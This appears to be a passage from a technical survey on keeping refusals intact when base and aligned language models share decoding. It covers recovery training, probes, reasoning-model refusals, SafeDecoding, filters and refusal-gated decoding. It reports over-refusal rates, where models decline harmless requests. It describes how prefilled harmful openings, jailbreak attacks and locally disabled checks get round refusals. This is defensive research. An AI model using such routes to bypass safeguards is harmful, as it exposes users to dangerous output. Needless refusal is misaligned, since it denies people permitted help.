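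It is less clear why the method works. A squared penalty pulls a score towards zero, which makes a token with a positive score less likely but could make one with a negative score more likely. Most of the base-favored tokens are punctuation and formatting. The method may work mainly by moving the model away from the base model's style after a harmful opening, without teaching it anything specific about harm.

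### Training from easy examples to hard ones

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, deepen safety training without writing recovery examples. They use direct preference optimization on pairs of responses to the same request, one safe and one unsafe. They train the model to make the safe response more likely relative to the unsafe one, measuring the change against a reference copy of the model.

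Usually the pairs come in random order and the reference stays fixed. Kumar and colleagues order the pairs by how difficult they are for the model. Before training, the model answers each request, and a small program measures how similar its answer is to each response in the pair:

margin = (similarity to the safe response) − (similarity to the unsafe response)

A pair with similarities of 0.8 and 0.5 has a margin of 0.3 and comes early, while a pair with 0.4 and 0.7 has a margin of −0.3 and comes late. Training has three stages of increasing difficulty, and each stage adds its harder pairs gradually. The model trained in each stage becomes the reference for the next.

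To see how deep the effect goes, the researchers took 200 unsafe responses and calculated the suppression of each token:

suppression = ln P_before(token) − ln P_after(token)

Between positions 20 and 100, mean suppression was 3.3 with standard training and 9.0 with the staged method, averaged over three models. A suppression of 3.3 means a token has become about 27 times less likely, and 9.0 means it has become about 8,100 times less likely.

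The staged method also did better when the researchers fixed the beginning of a harmful answer.

| Model | Harmful responses before safety training | After standard training | After staged training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 88.2% | 41.6% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.8% | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 82.0% | 34.2% | 15.3% |

The improvement is much smaller than one might expect from the suppression figures. Suppression measures how unlikely the model has become to write one particular harmful answer word for word. The lost probability may go to a refusal or to a different wording of the same answer. Recovery training is more direct because it specifies what the model should write instead.

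The changing reference is one likely reason for the deeper effect. Once a model clearly prefers the safe response, the training signal from that pair weakens. Resetting the reference strengthens it again, and the gap between safe and unsafe responses did jump at the start of each stage. Over-refusal on XSTest stayed near zero. The researchers had first removed refusals from all three models in the table so that they could start from a model without safety training. The ordinary versions already gave few harmful responses to direct requests, which left less to improve.

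In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues remove the refusal direction from the model's activations at random during training, so that the model has to learn to rebuild a refusal after losing it.

### Making the model reassess its own text

Any-Depth Alignment (Zhang et al., ICLR 2026) needs no retraining. It uses the assistant header, a few special tokens that mark where the model's turn begins. In safety training, refusals repeatedly come right after this header. If the software inserts the header in the middle of a harmful answer, the model often refuses, as if it were just starting to respond.

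The simpler of the method's two versions works as follows:

1. At regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, the software makes a temporary copy of the response.
2. It adds the assistant header to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens.
3. If these contain a refusal, the software returns the refusal and stops the response.
4. If not, it discards the copy and continues the original response.

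The method raised Gemma-2-9B's refusal rate after 500 tokens of a harmful answer from at most 1.3 per cent to between 79.2 and 93.6 per cent, depending on the test set. Claude Sonnet 4's rate rose above 95 per cent. The method worked less well for models with weaker safety training, such as a small DeepSeek reasoning model.

The other version reads the model's activations at the inserted header, without waiting for the model to write a refusal. It passes them to a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. Zhang and colleagues trained the probes on harmful and harmless conversations, sampling the activations every 25 tokens. The probes were more than 99.5 per cent accurate on held-out conversations, and they detected nearly all harmful answers at every depth up to 2,500 tokens, even in the DeepSeek model. With Gemma,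 they falsely flagged 0.4 per cent of XSTest responses and no more than 1.8 per cent on any of seven ordinary tests.

These results suggest that a model can detect that an answer is harmful while continuing to write it. If so, shallow alignment is partly a failure to use that information, which may explain why 256 examples were enough for recovery training.

The probes don't show that the model was judging the text all along, though. It may do so only when the header prompts it to, since activations at the last ordinary token separated harmful from harmless text much less well than those at the header. The researchers also trained the probes on labelled examples, so a successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. The simpler version's refusals are better evidence, because there the model itself acts on the information.

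The probes also remained more effective after later fine-tuning than recovery training did. After 1,000 steps of ordinary instruction training, they still caught more than 99 per cent of harmful answers at a depth of 100 tokens. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds. But some harmful text can reach the user before the next check, and anyone who runs the model on their own computer can switch the checks off.

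### Whether reasoning makes the opening less important

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer, which could give it time to identify a harmful request even after a bad start. Studies from 2025 and 2026 find that reasoning influences refusals, but whether the model refuses often depends on how the reasoning begins.

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave four models 1,946 harmful or borderline requests. For each request, a model wrote five chains of thought and then five answers from each chain. A judge program scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. Answers from the same chain varied much less than answers from different chains, which suggests that the models had not already decided whether to refuse before they began to reason. For gpt-oss-20B, the standard deviation of the scores was 0.003 once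 the chain was fixed.

To find where the decision to comply or refuse formed, the researchers chose requests for which different reasoning chains led to different outcomes. They cut each chain after every sentence and had the model finish it ten times. In a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the first sentence often determined the outcome. For one request, two first sentences with nearly the same meaning led one to compliance and the other to refusal in all 15 attempts. In gpt-oss-20B, whose developers had trained it to reason about safety rules, the decision formed more gradually.

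Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, find less deliberation, even in gpt-oss-20B. They trained a probe on the activations at the first token of the reasoning, and it predicted whether the model would eventually refuse with an accuracy of 76 to 88 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The word at that position predicted almost nothing. They then cut chains of thought at various points and sampled eight answers from each. If q is the share of refusals among the eight, their measure of disagreement is

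4 × q × (1 − q)

This measure of disagreement is 0 when all eight answers agree and 0.44 when one differs. It would average 0.875 if each answer were decided by a coin toss. After only a fifth of the reasoning, it was below 0.2 in every model.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Yamaguchi and colleagues traced the decision only for requests on which the reasoning made a difference, whereas Ri and colleagues averaged over all of theirs. Many requests are probably clear enough that the outcome is predictable from the start, and the reasoning decides some of the rest. The first fifth of a long reasoning chain can also contain many sentences, so a decision made there could still come well after the first few tokens.

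Reasoning didn't make the models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones either. When Ri and colleagues turned reasoning on, 70 to 97 per cent of requests had the same outcome as without it. Three of the four models complied more often with both harmful and harmless requests, while the fourth, gpt-oss-20B, refused more of both.

*First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. While these models read a harmful request, their activations partly resembled those of ordinary aligned models that refuse, but the resemblance dropped sharply at the first token they wrote. In tests on two of the models, starting the reasoning with a single safety-related word cut harmful responses from 37.4 to 4.5 per cent in the eight-billion-parameter model and from 49.2 to 20.1 per cent in the seven-billion one. Starting with a full eight-token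 phrase was less effective than the single word in both models.

Yang and colleagues then trained an artificial token for this position, which reduced the rates to 2.2 and 4.8 per cent. The token also raised over-refusal on XSTest, from 5.2 to 11.6 per cent in the eight-billion-parameter model and from 13.2 to 37.2 per cent in the seven-billion-parameter one. Other attempts to make reasoning safer have also increased over-refusal. In the tests by Ri and colleagues, a short safety reminder at the start of the reasoning lowered Olmo-3-7B-Think's compliance with harmful requests from 70.6 to 30.7 per cent, but raised refusals of harmless ones from 21.2 to 49.1 per cent.

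The end of the reasoning may also be a weak point. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that in several reasoning models with incomplete safety training, the internal signs of refusal stay strong during the reasoning, then fall sharply at the fixed tokens that close it, just before the answer.

Reasoning therefore seems mainly to move the critical point from the start of the answer to the start of the reasoning. If a base model wrote the first sentence of the reasoning, it could determine whether the response is a refusal before the answer began, and having the aligned model write the opening of the answer might come too late. Training a model to reason about safety rules may spread the decision over more of the text, as in gpt-oss-20B, but that model's refusal rate still fell below 10 per cent after 25 fixed tokens in the earlier tests.

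### When the aligned model gets the turn back

Apart from the inserted header, these remedies change what the aligned model would write but not the base model's probabilities. The base model is still as likely to start answering a harmful request or to continue such an answer.

The benefit therefore depends on how much of the response the aligned model writes after the opening. In the example above, it had a 5 per cent chance of turning back to a refusal at each token, and a 92.3 per cent chance of doing so within 50 tokens. If the router gives it only 10 of those tokens, the chance falls to 40.1 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and with two tokens it falls to 9.8 per cent.

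Which tokens the aligned model writes also matters. Under BACo's probability rule, it writes the words to which the base model assigns high probability, many of them mid-sentence. Recovery training suits this fairly well because its examples break off at random points. But a refusal needs more than one word. If the aligned model interrupts a harmful answer with "I", the base model will probably not assign a high probability to any next word, since such interruptions are rare in ordinary text. Under BACo's rule, the base model would then write the next word and could return to the harmful answer. Under nudging, the aligned model would write that word.

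Another weakness appears when the base model proposes tokens and the aligned model only accepts or rejects them. The recovery objective rewards the aligned model for giving the refusal a high probability, but it doesn't control how the model ranks the other tokens. In this invented example, the response already begins with part of a harmful answer.

| Next token | Aligned model before recovery training | After |
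|---|---|---|
| Begins a refusal | 0.010 | 0.970 |
| Continues the harmful answer | 0.600 | 0.018 |
| Continues it in other words | 0.200 | 0.006 |
| All others together | 0.190 | 0.006 |

The training has made the main harmful token 33 times less likely, but has moved it only from first place to second. This hardly matters when the aligned model writes alone, because it refuses 97 per cent of the time. But a system that accepts any proposal among the aligned model's three most likely tokens would accept both harmful ones, just as it would have before the training. To protect such a system, training would also have to push harmful tokens out of the top three. Exact speculative decoding preserves the full benefit of the training because it accepts tokens according to their probabilities.

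In systems that blend the two models, the benefit depends on whether the software averages their scores or their probabilities. If it averages scores, a token's weight in the blend is proportional to the square root of its probability under the aligned model. Staged training that makes a harmful token 8,100 times less likely under the aligned model therefore reduces its weight by a factor of 90. Averaging probabilities gives much less protection, because the token always keeps at least half the probability the base model assigns to it.

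Any-Depth Alignment depends less on the router. The aligned model can read text the base model wrote, so the software could insert the header and run the check whichever model is writing. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on harmful text written by another model, which is encouraging, but they let the aligned model continue after each check. In a shared response, a check every 100 tokens would still let the base model write up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the aligned model could stop it.

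## Decoding rules that protect refusals, and what they cost in variety

Recovery training changes the aligned model, so it helps only when that model is generating the text. A designer can instead leave both models unchanged and alter the decoding rule so that the base model has less influence over responses to harmful requests. Most such rules protect the opening of the response, which is also where the base model can add the most variety. How much a rule reduces variety depends largely on whether it applies to every request or only to risky ones.

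### Strengthening refusals in the first two tokens

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, developed an early rule of this kind to defend aligned models against attacks. They noticed that even when an attack makes a model likely to comply, words that begin a refusal remain among the model's most probable tokens. A decoding rule can therefore favor a refusal by raising the probability of words the model already ranks highly.

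The method needs a second, more cautious model, which the researchers call the expert. They collected 36 harmful requests, had the original model respond, kept only the responses that GPT-4 judged to be refusals, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on them. The software then chooses each of the first two tokens as follows:

1. It takes the k most probable tokens from each model, with k just large enough for the two lists to share at least five tokens.
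2. It gives each shared token the score P_original + 3 × (P_expert − P_original).
3. It rescales the scores so that they add up to 1, and chooses a token.

The original model writes the rest alone. Suppose it gives a refusing token a probability of 0.30 and an answering token 0.70, while the expert gives each of them 0.50. The refusing token's score is

0.30 + 3 × (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.90

and the answering token's is 0.10. On a harmless request the two models mostly agree, so the difference is close to zero and the original probabilities hardly change.

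Six kinds of attack succeeded against Vicuna, a chat model with weak safety training, in 40 to 100 per cent of attempts. With SafeDecoding, they succeeded in 0 to 9 per cent. Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of helpfulness, fell only from 6.70 to 6.63, and it took 7 per cent longer to generate responses. Llama-2's chat version fell a little more, from 6.38 to 6.07.

In 31 of 250 responses, however, the model first refused and then complied. Such a response contains a refusal phrase, so it would count as safe in the tally of successful attacks. Guarding more tokens might help, but Xu and colleagues stopped at two because applying the rule throughout could make responses overcautious and slow. They also warn that a short list of shared tokens can make responses less diverse.

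AlignBeam extends this idea to models with different vocabularies. Chawla and colleagues also tested SafeDecoding with a base model in place of the original model, using Qwen2.5-7B and its aligned version. The share of harmless responses to the standard HarmBench requests rose from 47.3 to 87.4 per cent. On WildJailbreak, where the harm is hidden, it rose only from 20.1 to 32.4 per cent. With the same two models, AlignBeam reached 98.2 per cent on HarmBench and 35.1 per cent on WildJailbreak, so it too did much worse when the harm was hidden.

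### Reserving the opening for one model

A simpler rule is to have the aligned model write the first k tokens alone. BACo reserves the first word for it, and Switch Generation reserves the first 50 tokens. This protects a refusal that starts within the reserved part if the base model then continues it, but not one that would start later, after a preamble or once the harm becomes apparent.

A provider can also use its interface to control how a response begins. Anthropic used to let developers supply the first words of Claude's response. According to a 2026 release note from the software maker Agno, *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM*, developers can no longer do this from version 4.6 onwards. A user's post on a Google developer forum, *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, includes the error message "This model does not support assistant message prefill."

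Prefilling had ordinary uses, such as making a response start in a particular data format. The developer ProAndMax writes in *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change* that Anthropic's migration guide recommends structured outputs or rewritten prompts instead.

Claude now writes its own opening, so text from an outside base model can't be used as the start of its response. The request can still include a complete draft from the base model for Claude to rewrite. Developers of open models can't impose the same restriction, since anyone who runs the model can set the first tokens of its response.

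### Fixed refusals and filters

Chawla and colleagues compared several other safeguards on the base model Llama-3.1-8B. One starts the response with a fixed sentence declining the request. Two others use the LlamaGuard filter: one checks the request and the other checks the finished response. The table gives the share of responses that contained a refusal phrase.

| Safeguard | AdvBench (harmful) | Sorry-Bench (harmful) | OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | JailbreakBench (harmless part) |
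|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 10.9% | 11.0% | 10.0% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 15.6% | 15.2% | 14.7% | 10.0% |
| Fixed refusal opening | 97.7% | 63.0% | 23.7% | 29.0% |
| LlamaGuard checks the request | 99.4% | 85.5% | 34.5% | 38.0% |
| LlamaGuard checks the response | 99.4% | 83.4% | 34.6% | 39.0% |
| AlignBeam | 94.4% | 61.4% | 22.3% | 26.0% |

Safety instructions barely helped, probably because a base model hasn't been trained to follow them. The filters caught more harmful requests than the other methods did, but also refused more harmless ones. On OR-Bench-Hard, the base model alone refused 11.0 per cent of requests. The request filter raised that rate by 23.5 percentage points and the fixed opening by 12.7.

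The 23.7 per cent refusal rate for the fixed opening is puzzling, because the opening contains "I cannot", which is on the list of refusal phrases. If the software had added the opening to every response and counted it, the rate would have been 100 per cent. Perhaps the count covers only what the base model wrote next. In that case, the model dropped the refusal on about three-quarters of these harmless requests, but the user would still have received a response that began with a refusal. A fixed refusal makes more sense after another check has flagged the request.

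A request filter suits a system with two models better than these over-refusal rates suggest, because the software can send a flagged request to the aligned model instead of refusing it. The aligned model then answers or refuses, so a harmless request flagged by mistake can still get an answer, though with less variety. The main weakness is a harmful request that the filter misses, because the base model then writes part of the response as usual.

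A response checker can also catch harm that appears late in the text. On the 62 contextual HarmBench requests, the response filter refused every time and the request filter 95.2 per cent of the time. In the earlier example, the shared system had a 21.4 per cent risk of a harmful response. If a checker caught 95 per cent of those responses, the risk would be

0.214 × 0.05 = 0.0107

which is about the same as the aligned model's own risk of 0.010. But the user must wait for the complete response, unless the checker reads it as the model writes.

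Some checkers are far too strict with certain models. Xu and colleagues tested a method in which the model judges its own finished response. It lowered Vicuna's MT-Bench score from 6.70 to 6.48, but Llama-2's fell from 6.38 to 1.31, apparently because Llama-2 kept classifying harmless responses as harmful. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) similarly reports that how often several defences caused needless refusals depended on the model as well as the defence. These refusals were consistently more common on XSTest, which contains alarming-sounding requests, than in ordinary conversation.

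Speed depends heavily on how the software applies the filter. In Chawla and colleagues' tests, the LlamaGuard request filter made responses take 4.1 to 6.0 times as long, but their software was set up to write three responses to each request. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) used a newer LlamaGuard to screen requests before a single response, and the typical delay was only 4.5 to 18.7 per cent.

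### Limiting the base model to open-ended tasks

Wang and colleagues recommend BACo for open-ended writing but not for safety-critical uses. This limit sacrifices little variety, because users seldom want varied answers to a question with one correct answer. It also keeps the base model out of some tasks where a mistake could do serious harm.

But an open-ended request can still be harmful. Someone can ask for dangerous information as part of a story, and a rule based only on the type of task would let the base model write the opening of the response. The limit therefore reduces how often the base model is used, but doesn't protect refusals when the base model does take part.

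### How an aligned opening narrows the response

To see what reserving the opening costs, one needs a measure of how many continuations a model seriously considers. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, use the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens:

B = exp(H / N)

Here H is the entropy of the whole response and N is its length in tokens. If the model chooses between two equally likely tokens at every step, H / N is 0.693 and B is 2. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, H / N is 0.325 and B is 1.38, because one of the two tokens rarely appears.

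The researchers compared base and aligned Llama models on tasks from exam questions to stories, drawing 50 responses to estimate each branching factor. Alignment reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall. The reduction was often greatest at the start of the response, where in some cases the branching factor fell from 12 to 1.2. Over five tokens, that is a drop from about 249,000 effective openings (12⁵) to about 2.5. Having the aligned model write those five tokens would remove useful variety along with the many trivial differences between openings.

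An aligned opening may also narrow the text that follows. Both kinds of model became more predictable as their responses grew, even when the prompt was a string of random characters. When the researchers replaced the text so far with random tokens in one experiment, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued. They conclude that a model's own earlier text gradually narrows its choices, in addition to the effect of alignment, and that unexpected text can widen them again.

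Yang and colleagues used Nudging to test whether an aligned-style opening is enough to narrow a base model's output, with Llama-3-70B as the base model and Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the aligned one. Most of the aligned model's words came early, and the branching factor dropped. They take this as evidence that a few stylistic words can lead a base model to a narrow range of continuations it had already learned.

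The experiment does not isolate the effect of the opening, though, because the aligned model could also add words later, and it always did so where the base model had the most options. Replacing the base model's choice at those points could reduce variety even if the opening had no lasting effect. A cleaner test would fix the first few words and leave the rest to the base model.

Having the aligned model write the opening evidently doesn't remove all the variety. Switch Generation's film reviews were far more varied than the aligned model's, but its switcher had been trained on that task, and a simpler router might recover less variety.

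The start of a response may be the best place to add variety, but it is also the part that most needs protection when the request is harmful. When Yang and colleagues interrupted a reasoning model's answers to exam questions at the 25th or 200th token and had it continue differently, its accuracy dropped substantially. They recommend branching early, while many continuations are still plausible, and BACo's best router does roughly that.

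### Checking for a refusal first

A rule that reserves the opening of every response for the aligned model reduces variety even on requests that model wouldn't refuse. Howard and colleagues avoid this with refusal-gated decoding, which first checks whether the aligned model would refuse and then decides how to write the response. They designed it for high temperatures, where an aligned model writes more varied text but refuses less reliably.

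1. The aligned model begins a trial response, always taking its most probable token.
2. After each token, the software compares the trial with a list of refusal openings. A word such as "I" still matches, because it could begin one of them.
3. If the trial stops matching, the software discards it and has the model write a new response at the high temperature.
4. If the trial continues to match, the model completes it and the software returns the refusal.

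In a system with two models, the third step could pass the request to the router instead. Because the software discards the trial, the router would start with the same probabilities as if there had been no check. The base model could then help write the opening of an ordinary response, but it could not replace a refusal that the check had found.

Howard and colleagues tested seven aligned models at a temperature of 2.0. Without the check, the models kept 91.9 per cent of the refusals they gave when always choosing the most probable token, compared with 98.3 per cent with it. The benefit was larger over repeated attempts. In ten attempts without the check, the models gave at least one coherent non-refusal to 14.5 to 38.2 per cent of the requests each would normally refuse. The check reduced this to between 1.5 and 11.9 per cent. It made responses to other requests only 2.2 to 4.3 per cent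 slower.

The researchers also compared the check with three classifiers that screen requests. Two are separate models, LlamaGuard and Shieldstral, and the third uses the aligned model's activations. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on JailbreakBench.

| Method | Refusals kept | Other requests that keep varied sampling |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 92.0% | 100% |
| LlamaGuard | 96.9% | 88.7% |
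| Shieldstral | 99.4% | 47.4% |
| Activation classifier | 100% | 22.7% |
| Trial response | 100% | 100% |

The classifiers preserved more refusals but turned off varied sampling for many requests that the model was willing to answer. This loss is unusually high here because JailbreakBench pairs each harmful request with a similar harmless one. On a broader set of requests, between 79.5 and 93.2 per cent of the answered requests kept varied sampling. The trial response does better mainly because it tests what this particular model would do, whereas a classifier's criteria for harm may differ from the model's.

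*Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025), a successor to SafeDecoding, also adapts to the request, but does so by comparing two models. A small safety-trained model drafts tokens, and a larger model computes its own probabilities for the same positions. The software measures at regular intervals how often the two match. Frequent matches suggest a harmless request, so the software favours usefulness. When matches are less frequent, it gives the safety-trained model more influence.

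This signal would probably work less well for a base model and its aligned version, because they also disagree at the start of harmless responses, where alignment training changed words such as "Hello" and "Here". A rule based on agreement could treat this difference in style as a sign of danger and remove variety where it is wanted. The trial response avoids this problem because it uses only the aligned model.

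### Where the trial response fails

The trial protects only refusals that the software detects. The software missed 20.3 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusals, mostly because the model used unfamiliar wording or deflected the request without openly declining. The model still refused most of these requests when it sampled a new response, so only 4.3 per cent of its refusals were lost.

A base model would probably make such misses more costly. Suppose a shared system refuses only 30 per cent of the requests that the check misses. It would then lose

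0.203 × 0.70 = 0.142

or 14.2 per cent of Qwen's refusals. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose refusals are more uniform, the check missed only 2.5 per cent, and the same calculation gives a loss of 1.8 per cent. Developers would therefore need to fit the list to the aligned model they use, as Howard and colleagues did by adding between 2 and 20 openings for each model.

A more lenient variant of the check let the trial continue if refusing words were still fairly likely, even when the model's most likely next word was something else. This raised the share of refusals that Llama kept on the more varied set from 98.5 to 99.3 per cent. But on JailbreakBench, where the original check already kept every refusal, the share of responses that correctly answered or refused fell from 89.4 to 84.0 per cent.

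Another variant uses the aligned model's activations to predict whether it will refuse, right after it processes the request, and runs the trial only if the prediction is uncertain. This reduced the typical delay to at most 0.5 per cent. For most of the models, this variant could also detect some refusals with unfamiliar wording.

None of these versions corrects the aligned model's mistakes about which requests to refuse. If the model refuses a harmless request, the check preserves that refusal, and if it complies with a harmful one, the base model can help write the response. Models that reason before answering are also harder to check, because the refusal may come only after a long chain of thought. Howard and colleagues turned reasoning off in the five models they describe as allowing it.

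A model trained to give safe partial help may respond to a risky request with general advice and leave out the dangerous details, without using a refusal phrase. The software would treat this careful response as an ordinary answer, discard it, and let the base model help write a new one.
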